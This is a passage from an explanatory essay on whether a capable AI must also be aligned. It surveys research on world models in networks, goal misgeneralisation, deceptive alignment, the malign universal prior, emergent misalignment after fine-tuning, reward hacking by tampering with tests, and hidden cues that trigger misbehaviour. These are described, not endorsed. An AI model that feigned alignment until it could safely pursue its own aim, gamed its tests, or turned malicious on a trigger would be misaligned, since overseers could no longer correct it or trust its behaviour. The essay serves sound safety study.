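Mikulik and colleagues also compared the two systems' memories. They trained another network to translate the LSTM's memory into the Bayesian predictor's record (for a coin, the counts of heads and tails), and the translated record led to the right outputs. Translating in the other direction often worked less well, probably because the LSTM may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently even though they give the same counts. The LSTM seems to hold the Bayesian predictor's information plus some unnecessary details. But on the two-button problems, the memories of untrained networks also matched the Bayesian record fairly closely, perhaps because a large random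 network retains traces of all its inputs. Finding information in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

There is a mathematical reason for the outputs to match. A network that learns to predict usually does so by minimising a score, which charges it −log q whenever something happens to which it gave probability q. If heads really has a 60% chance given the tosses so far, a network that gives heads a probability of q has an average score of

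−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

If an outcome has a 60% chance, a network's expected loss is lowest when it predicts a probability of 0.6. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states the general theorem that the exact Bayesian prediction has the lowest possible expected loss, whatever the network's design. The prior is the mix of problems in the training data. This theorem is the simplest form of the optimistic case, because a network that gets close enough to the lowest loss must give nearly Bayesian outputs. However, it doesn't show that training will get that close, and nobody can write down the corresponding prior for a language model.

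Agarwal and colleagues tested how close real training gets to the exact probabilities, using *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models, with about 2.7 million weights. In one task, each sequence gradually reveals a new secret code that pairs 20 symbols with 20 others. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many to memorise. Once a sequence has revealed 16 pairs, four symbols are left, each with an exact probability of ¼, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. On average, the transformer's uncertainty was within 0.003 bits of the exact value. A plain layered network of the same size, which received the whole sequence at once, was off by 1.85 bits.

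In another task, the hidden fact keeps changing. Each sequence begins by describing a new source, which moves at random among five hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its state. An exact algorithm updates the probability of each state after every symbol. A transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols had an average error of 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.0288 bits at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take this smooth growth as strong evidence that the transformer learned a rule that works at any length. The errors are still small, but the exact algorithm's error does not grow with length, and the transformer's error at 50 symbols is nearly 400 times its error at 20. The precision also seems to depend on details of design or training, because a second transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on this task.

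Agarwal and colleagues then trained a version without *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, in its last two layers. Its error was about 0.0016 bits on sequences of 20 symbols but 1.79 bits on sequences of 50. Complete ignorance about five possibilities is 2.32 bits, so this version was almost useless at that length. Tests on short sequences alone would have shown hardly any difference between the two versions.

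*Universal priors* (2026) gives another example of behaviour that changes with length, in a transformer trained to estimate many related unknown quantities from noisy data. Where the exact Bayesian estimates are easy to compute, the transformer's estimates came very close to them. On inputs of other lengths, its outputs fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood of the data to a power α. If α is ½, 100 observations count for about as much as 50 would under the standard rule.

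### Beliefs inside a transformer

A network could predict almost exactly without storing anything like a Bayesian's beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues therefore looked inside transformers trained on simple sources (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

One of their examples is a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out the source's position in the cycle. After "0, 1", the next digit must be the random one. After "1, 0", either the 0 was the random digit and the next digit is 0, or the 1 was the random digit and the next digit is 1. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the cases differ in what can follow it. After "0, 1" and any third digit, the fourth must be 0, whereas after "1, 0, 0" the fourth must be 1. A good predictor therefore has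 to distinguish the two cases, even though it is trained only to predict the next digit.

A *belief state* is the observer's set of probabilities for the source's hidden states. Shai and colleagues looked for weighted sums of a transformer's internal numbers that reproduced the exact belief states. For a source with three hidden states, the exact beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the same fractal appeared in the 64 internal numbers they examined. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the method alone wasn't producing it.

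A second source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The transformer kept these states distinct, even though predicting the next symbol does not require it. Distances between its internal representations closely followed the distances between exact beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). For distances between next-symbol predictions, R² was 0.31.

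These systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues point out that they found the beliefs but did not test whether the transformer updates them by Bayes' rule. They cite a hand-built network that solves the second problem perfectly without storing the beliefs in this simple form, so a network doesn't need the arrangement they found to succeed at the task. Gradient descent found it in these cases, but nobody has proved that it always would.

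They also cite later work that found the same beliefs in recurrent networks, which include LSTMs. Agarwal and colleagues' LSTMs did well on the secret codes but had errors of about 0.41 bits when the hidden state kept changing, and the researchers concluded that the design cannot handle such changes. The later work makes that conclusion look too strong. The LSTMs may have failed because each sequence came from a new source, or because of how the researchers trained them.

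### Two ways to add on a clock

Hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers have trained small networks on sums of this kind, usually ones that wrap at a number larger than 12, and then worked out the steps the networks use.

Nanda and colleagues found a method that places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. A network can do this by representing each angle as a sine and a cosine, since

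cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Sines and cosines are the building blocks of Fourier analysis. Nobody programmed this formula into the networks, so the result looked like good evidence that gradient descent finds the methods a mathematician would choose.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks very similar to those of Nanda and colleagues tend to use a different method. They also place the numbers on a circle, but then use the point halfway between the two. For 8 and 6, the halfway point lies towards 7 o'clock. For 1 and 1, it is at 1 o'clock, directly opposite. For every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock, the halfway point lies on the straight line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 4 and 10, because their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every such line. The networks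 often run several imperfect copies of the method in parallel.

The first method is called the Clock and the second the Pizza, after the slices that the lines cut. As the network's width or attention strength changes, the method that training produces switches abruptly from one to the other. This is a problem for attempts to analyse a heuristic by analysing the rigorous algorithm, because two networks can do the same sums and have almost the same design, yet a step-by-step account of one would be wrong about the other.

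*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In a Pizza network for a circle of 59 numbers, one group of units responds to numbers about four apart, which narrows the answer to candidates with that spacing. Other groups have other spacings, and the right answer is the candidate they all share. The paper finds this pattern in both Clock and Pizza networks.

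Both descriptions can be correct. The abstract algorithm explains how the groups of units divide the computation, but only the detailed description shows why a Pizza network has trouble with opposite numbers. A designer who wants to predict errors may need the detailed description.

General language models, which are trained on much more than arithmetic, seem to do arithmetic less neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes their method as a "bag of heuristics". It classifies individual units by the answers they promote, such as answers within some range or with a certain pattern of digits. For 47 + 38, one unit might promote answers between 80 and 90, and another might promote answers that end in 5. Together they pick out 85, although neither unit computes the sum.

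Separate rules can narrow down the answer to a sum much as several groups of units do for a sum on a circle. The groups of units give a few regularly spaced sets of candidates, so a mathematician can check whether they always leave a single answer. But a large collection of separate rules may leave gaps, and nobody can predict where they are without examining the rules or testing the sums.

### Whether a network that gives directions has a map

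Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a full-size version of the taxi drivers' problem by training transformers to give directions between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. One network, with 89 million weights, learned from shortest routes. Two others, with 1.5 billion weights each, learned from routes that would be shortest if street lengths varied a little and from random walks, respectively. All three are much larger than the networks trained on coins, secret codes and clock sums, but small compared with current language models.

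The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. In all three networks, nearly every proposed next turn was legal. But proposing legal turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

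Their stricter test uses two routes that bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, so the same onward routes must be legal after both. A network with a perfect map would score 1. The network trained on random wanderings scored 0.50, and the others scored 0.10 and 0.05. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the first network's directions, it had streets that pointed the wrong way and flyovers that do not exist. A correct map with random errors added at the same rate looked much better. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

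In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disputed this for the network trained on random wanderings. They looked for an internal pattern for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections this pattern identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network uses these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with the pattern for another intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from that intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection instead.

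A network with a good map can still give impossible directions. Beckmann and colleagues found that thousands of intersections share a small set of internal dimensions, so their patterns overlap. On a familiar kind of trip, the signal for the correct intersection is strong enough to prevent confusion. But the trips used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long trip, if the destination is still far away, the signal weakens and the pattern of a wrong intersection can take over. The network then proposes turns that would be legal somewhere else.

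The network had correctly located the taxi in all 146 pairs of routes examined from the stricter test, including the 94 pairs that failed. The failures arose later, when the onward routes led into unfamiliar conditions. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on trips with forced detours from 63% to 72%. This supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed, so either the repair is crude or something else also goes wrong.

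Beckmann and colleagues' measurements of the other two networks support the original conclusion:

| Routes used in training | Score on the stricter test (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid trips when one turn in ten is a forced detour (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections with a reliable internal pattern (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
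| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

(The detours in the table replace the network's choice with the legal turn that it ranked last. The last column depends on how researchers read the network. Vafa and colleagues used another method and could identify the taxi's position in 91% of examples from the network trained on shortest routes.)

The network that was best at finding short routes had one of the worst maps. Without detours, 99% of its trips were valid, but replacing one turn in a hundred reduced this to 66%. These results fit the world-model theorems, which apply to systems that cope with many goals or many changes. The network trained on random walks learned the map because it had to continue from many unusual positions, while the network trained on shortest routes rarely left those routes and could find its way without an accurate map.

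Even the network with the good map navigates by tracking its position, favouring legal turns, and using an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they disabled the compass, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. A route planner would instead search the map for a complete route, so the network resembles that rigorous algorithm more in the information it holds than in the steps it takes.

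Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on seating puzzles, including GPT-4, then a leading model. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set but not the other, and it scored only 0.21 on the equivalent of the stricter map test. All eight models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

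### Orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipse and also applies to problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, but its predictions of the force were poor. A network that already worked with masses and distances should have needed few examples, because the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

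Vafa and colleagues next used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems and got five different wrong formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not involve distance. When they gave a simple learning method the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The results show that the network had no single law that it could apply to the new task. It probably doesn't contain five strange laws of gravity either, since a search of this kind always returns some formula.

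Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks trained to predict moves learn enough about the board to predict legal moves, and treat different boards with the same legal moves as similar. Vafa and colleagues further trained such networks to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping of Manhattan intersections that allow the same turns, alongside an accurate map. They think this grouping is useful, because confusing two such intersections does no immediate harm.

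*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure in the orbit experiment to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated symbol, so at the start of training, two neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. To estimate distances well enough to calculate the force of gravity, the network had to learn from examples which bins were close together, and it learned this poorly. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed positions from the network's internal representations, R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

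In smaller experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this internal map depends on the amount of training data D and the number of bins V. The remaining error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then tend to build up from one prediction to the next, but adding noise to the training examples makes the network more robust.

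With these changes, a transformer that receives a long history of positions learns to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. If it receives only the most recent positions, it learns to represent forces, as Newton did. The mathematics suggests why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (Δt)² × (acceleration)

The two latest positions and the acceleration due to gravity are enough to predict how the motion continues. With a long history, another method is to fit an ellipse to the past positions and extend it, which doesn't require calculating gravity.

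Training on orbits can therefore lead to Kepler's method, Newton's method or neither, depending on choices that look like technical details. Liu and colleagues regard these choices as simple and general, since they aren't specific to gravity. But a researcher needs some idea of the right answer to choose a short history. In a field where nobody knows the underlying law, a researcher who gets good predictions from the long-history network might have no reason to suspect that a better explanation exists.

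### Superhuman Go programs with blind spots

The rigorous way to play the board game Go, as in chess, is to search the complete tree of moves. A program that could carry out this method, called *minimax*, would never lose from a winning position. The tree is far too large to search completely, so the strongest programs combine a neural network with a limited search. The network selects promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these results to look ahead. KataGo, a leading program of this type, plays far better than any human.

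*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that superhuman Go programs can lose to opponents that do not play Go well. These opponents win by steering the game into positions that the programs misjudge, though even weak human players can handle them. The paper reports no known earlier exploitation of these weaknesses, even though many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games.

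These networks are small compared with today's largest language models, but they are among the strongest systems ever built for their task. Their success in ordinary games showed that they choose good moves in the positions that arise when both sides try to play well. Minimax's guarantee, however, covers every position, and an opponent looking for a program's mistakes can reach positions that ordinary games almost never produce. A program that plays badly in such positions also does not meet the premise of the world-model theorems, which require competence across the whole range of goals.

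Later defences were partly effective and reduced playing strength only slightly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimates the strength of several defended programs on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One of them, examining 4,096 positions per move, had a rating of 5,017, which was 107 points below the undefended version. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877, so by the Elo formula a player with that rating would beat this program about once in 700 games. A user could not tell from either version's rating that a much weaker opponent might win.

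## The pessimistic case that alignment depends on what performance does not fix

The Go programs that lost to weak opponents had excellent records, and years of ordinary games had not exposed the fault. On the pessimistic view, an AI system's goals could also have a fault that long, successful use does not expose, and the harm could be far greater than a lost game.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands creates a dilemma. If an AI lacks this aspect, it is probably not capable enough to protect humanity. If the AI has it, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large unexplained influence will probably make the designers miss it. The argument concerns agents that build detailed models of the world and carry out plans based on them, so it does not apply to systems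 such as a classifier of cat photographs.

For the dilemma to hold, a pessimist must also show that two systems can perform equally well and still differ in whether they are safe. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it works, and their ignorance did little harm because they could see whether a patient's pain went away. If designers could observe an AI's alignment as easily as its competence, they too could manage without an explanation.

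### Goals that earn the same reward

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to increase a reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the network learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the network generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end, still dodging monsters on the way.

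On every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" both earn 10 points, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Going right seems to be the easier rule to learn. More levels of the same kind don't help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that still learned to go right after training on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin on the right. But when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more often.

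*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that breaks down in a new setting can cause accidents, but one that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal can steer towards outcomes much worse than doing nothing.

Sometimes the training data doesn't show which goal the designers meant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted it to find lines, it failed, but a person with the same training would also have had to guess.

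Another of their agents earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking them up always helped. The agent came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and in new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

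In another of their experiments, the distribution shift came from the agent's own progress, not from any outside change to the environment. The agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned it more points. Once it could cut down nearly every tree, it went through a long period with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back from nothing, it drove them extinct and could never earn points again.

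These are small experiments from 2021 and 2022, and "goal" describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. The remedies are simple once somebody knows which two goals to separate. A designer who notices that the coin is always on the right can move a few coins. *CoinRun* reports that its algorithm kept learning in the new levels, without any reward information there, and pursued the coin. But for an AI that should do what people want, nobody has a list of everything that happens to coincide with that in training.

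Armstrong and Mindermann have argued that it is essentially impossible to work out a system's utility function from its behaviour alone, because for any behaviour there is a utility function that justifies it. Kosoy disagrees. The optimistic theorems do not resolve this, since they leave an agent's goals open.

### Losses that disappear in an average

A regret bound usually limits only the average, so it can allow rare, disastrous losses. For example, a guarantee that regret averages at most 0.001 per decision allows a system that loses 0.001 every time, but also one that decides perfectly except once in a million decisions, when it loses 1,000. If the second system makes ten million decisions a day, it will cause about ten of these large losses a day.

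Tests have the same problem. A trial of 100,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of showing no large loss. Testers need about three million decisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Training can only correct errors that occur during training, so it may not fix such a fault.

A strict enough bound on average regret would solve the problem in theory. If every serious failure adds at least 1,000 to total regret, the fraction of decisions that end in serious failure is at most the average regret divided by 1,000. At ten million decisions a day, keeping the expected number of failures to at most one in ten years would require the average regret to be 36,500 times smaller, or about 0.00000003. Nobody can prove a bound anywhere near that strict for a large network, although some researchers hope to estimate the chance of a rare failure from the network's weights, without waiting for one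 to happen.

These calculations assume that the decisions in the trial resemble those the system will make in use. If a system fails only when real money or power is at stake, three million harmless trials may not reveal the failure.

### Networks that search for plans of their own

Gradient descent searches for network weights that score well. The resulting network might also carry out a search. For example, a maze-running network might have learned reactions such as "turn right at a red wall", or it might compare several routes and choose the best by some internal standard. The training score depends on the route taken, not on the standard used to choose it.

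In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues called this possibility *learned optimisation*. Natural selection, by comparison, favours whatever leaves more descendants, but the people it produced care more about food and love, as Langosco and colleagues point out. For most of history those aims led to children anyway, but with contraception people can pursue love very capably and have no children.

Learned optimisation would make goal misgeneralisation more serious, since a system that searches for plans can invent new ones in situations that training never covered. It could also make good behaviour almost useless as evidence of alignment. Suppose a system has an aim its designers would reject and predicts that training will change its weights if it acts on that aim. Its best plan is to behave well now and pursue the aim later. It would then behave like an aligned system until it predicted that it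 could safely act on its own aim. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*.

No one knows how often gradient descent produces networks of this kind. There is some reason to expect planners, because a planner can be more compact than a list of reactions, just as a map takes less room than a list of every route. But the network with an accurate map of Manhattan did not search for complete routes, so success at a task that looks like planning is weak evidence that the network contains a planner.

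### An ideal predictor that might be unsafe

One might hope to avoid these problems by replacing the trained network with a method that mathematics defines completely. Kosoy's theory starts from such a method, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody could actually run. AIXI learns by Bayes' rule, chooses actions by expected utility, and uses Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior*, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

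A predictor's surprise at an event is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to that event. The universal prior's total surprise can exceed that of any predictor computable by an n-bit program by at most about n bits, however long the data continue.

In 2016 Christiano argued that this prior may nevertheless be malign. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that others elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. If they wanted to influence those decisions, they could make some easily described part of their universe display a forecast of our data. A short program that simulates their universe and reads the display would then be one of the hypotheses in the prior. It would predict correctly for years, then give a false answer when it mattered most.

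This hypothesis competes with the honest one, and Christiano thought it might win. The honest program has to specify our laws of physics and then the exact location of the agent's camera, whereas the simulated beings can pick a place that takes few bits to describe. If their program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it starts with about a million times the weight. Kosoy makes the related complaint that AIXI measures simplicity in terms of the agent's own observations, although physics would be very complicated to describe through the colours on somebody's retina.

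The guarantee still holds, but it allows dangerous errors. If the honest program is 300 bits long, the theorem allows 300 bits of extra surprise. A prediction that is wrong with 99.9% confidence uses about 10 bits, so the theorem allows about 30 such errors and doesn't limit when they occur. A few errors at chosen moments could be catastrophic, just as a small average regret can include a few large losses.

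The argument depends on many speculative assumptions. The beings must exist, take an interest in our predictions, and forecast our data well enough for their program to keep significant weight. Nobody can check whether this happens, because nobody can compute the universal prior, and it is unclear whether any practical system would have the same fault. Still, the theorem does not rule the scenario out, because it limits how wrong the predictions are but not who benefits from the errors. A rigorous definition and a proof of good performance are therefore not enough to ensure alignment.

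### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Experiments on language models give the pessimistic view its most direct support. In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. Afterwards, the model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, it included the view that AI should enslave humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

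This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of answers in the original experiment were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One was trained on secure code and stayed aligned. The other learned to write the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but the users in its training examples requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. It also passed the general tests. The two models trained on insecure code learned to give the same answers, so whether a model turned malicious depended on the reason for the requests in its training examples.

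Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. This is good evidence that Betley and colleagues had not predicted it, but not of what other researchers would have predicted if asked. Part of the result had a precedent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that harmful fine-tuning can misalign a model, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken its alignment somewhat.

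The effect has held up well in later work. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice on health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also reproduced it with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries little information, so they suspect that the training activated something the model already represented. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts.

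Researchers agree less about what such percentages measure. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. A standard automated judge marked 5.9% of one model's coherent answers as misaligned, and 4.5% of another's. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Either harmless training can also corrupt a model, or the judge marks some merely odd answers as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

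### What one line in a training prompt can change

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A programming model might, for example, tamper with the tests for its code. In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to reward hack in training became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that stating in the training prompts that reward hacking was allowed reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic began to use the technique in training its Claude models.

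The training scored the models in the same way with or without the extra statement. Only the wording of the request differed, but this changed what the models learned about how to behave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn to link cheating with bad character from the text they first train on. Permission breaks the link, because a well-behaved assistant might also exploit a loophole if told it was fine.

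The technique is known as *inoculation prompting*, and its effect can depend heavily on small differences in wording. Tan and colleagues tested it on insecure code in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Training prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all the emergent misalignment, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well, a difference few people would have predicted from the meanings of the two words.

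Wichers and colleagues sketch a theory of the technique in another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). A good instruction should make the model show as much of the bad trait as possible before training, and as little of the good one. If the instruction already produces the bad behaviour, training has little left to change. Developers can measure both traits beforehand, so the theory gives practical advice, but Wichers and colleagues say its predictions are not always accurate.

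### Clean tests and hidden triggers

A developer who finds misalignment can add harmless examples to the training data or train on them afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested both remedies and re-examined the model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. All the models looked aligned or very nearly so on the usual questions. The researchers then added a cue that resembled the suspect part of the training data.

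| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes and 80% harmless recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation | An instruction to answer in a programming format | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 harmless conversations | The same programming format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
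| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A mention of preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

(The first row concerns a single question; the others average over eight.)

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training reduces the error on bad examples both by making the model worse in general and by making it worse in contexts like those of the examples. Harmless data counteract the general change but may leave the context-specific one in place. The misbehaviour that a cue triggers is still broad, so a question about a fishing trip can bring out harmful advice that has nothing to do with recipes.

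Some of the cues are hard to guess. In one experiment, the training data matched details of Hitler's life, and every example included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training instruction, they nearly always did. They also often did so when told never to adopt any unexpected characters, apparently because that instruction shares several words with the original.

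The problem also occurs outside artificial datasets. In Anthropic's study, ordinary safety training removed the misalignment on conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model carried out tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised training, and some of the effects they found are weak. When harmless training followed the insecure code, fewer than one answer in 200 was misaligned, even with the cue. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training examples also helps. After DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the same prompt. Training on examples with reasoning reduced this to 3.1%.

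### Whether a theory could capture these details

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment follows rules, even though small details can have large effects on it. They averaged a model's internal activity across the training prompts before fine-tuning, then measured how far the activity on 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the model gave its most harmful answers to the closest prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They grouped the prompts in bins of up to 20 and chose the best layer of each network, both of which tend to strengthen the correlation, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

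Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The test questions are ordinary requests for advice or opinion, so training data in the form of code resemble them less. That explains the drop well for bad medical advice, but it is less clear why turning insecure code into advice also reduced misalignment.

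Zhang and colleagues found a weaker relationship of the same kind. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in its alignment scores afterwards. They also trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, to see whether any would let it learn the advice equally well and stay better aligned in general. None did to any meaningful extent. This is discouraging for anyone hoping for an easy fix, but it also suggests that the outcome does not depend on every detail of the training procedure.

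A stricter test is to predict misalignment in models and datasets the forecaster has never seen. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects over 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehaviour in a given model. It scores forecasters by how often they rank a case where misbehaviour increased above one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that combined an AI auditor's assessment of the data with three other signals, including how common each kind of misbehaviour had been in earlier runs, scored 0.80.

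On a test with equal numbers of both outcomes, the better system was right 69.7% of the time, which is better than chance but still far from what a safety decision would need. The questions also concern only multiple-choice answers. When Chen and colleagues used the system's signals to remove suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests but showed little benefit in a broader test of behaviour.

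Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature for a "toxic persona" that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved the misaligned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to stories about villains and domination in web text. But Li and colleagues found no single direction that works for all datasets. When they removed the "misalignment direction" found in a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

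Even if villains in the training text cause misalignment, changing that text may not be enough to prevent it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing the text on which models first train lowered their ordinary rate of misalignment, but all four models tested still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that early exposure to a misaligned way of doing a task made misalignment spread further when the task was hard, but had little effect when it was easy. The regularities found so far fit the cases people have measured, but nobody has derived them from how training works.

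### Whether good values are easy to learn

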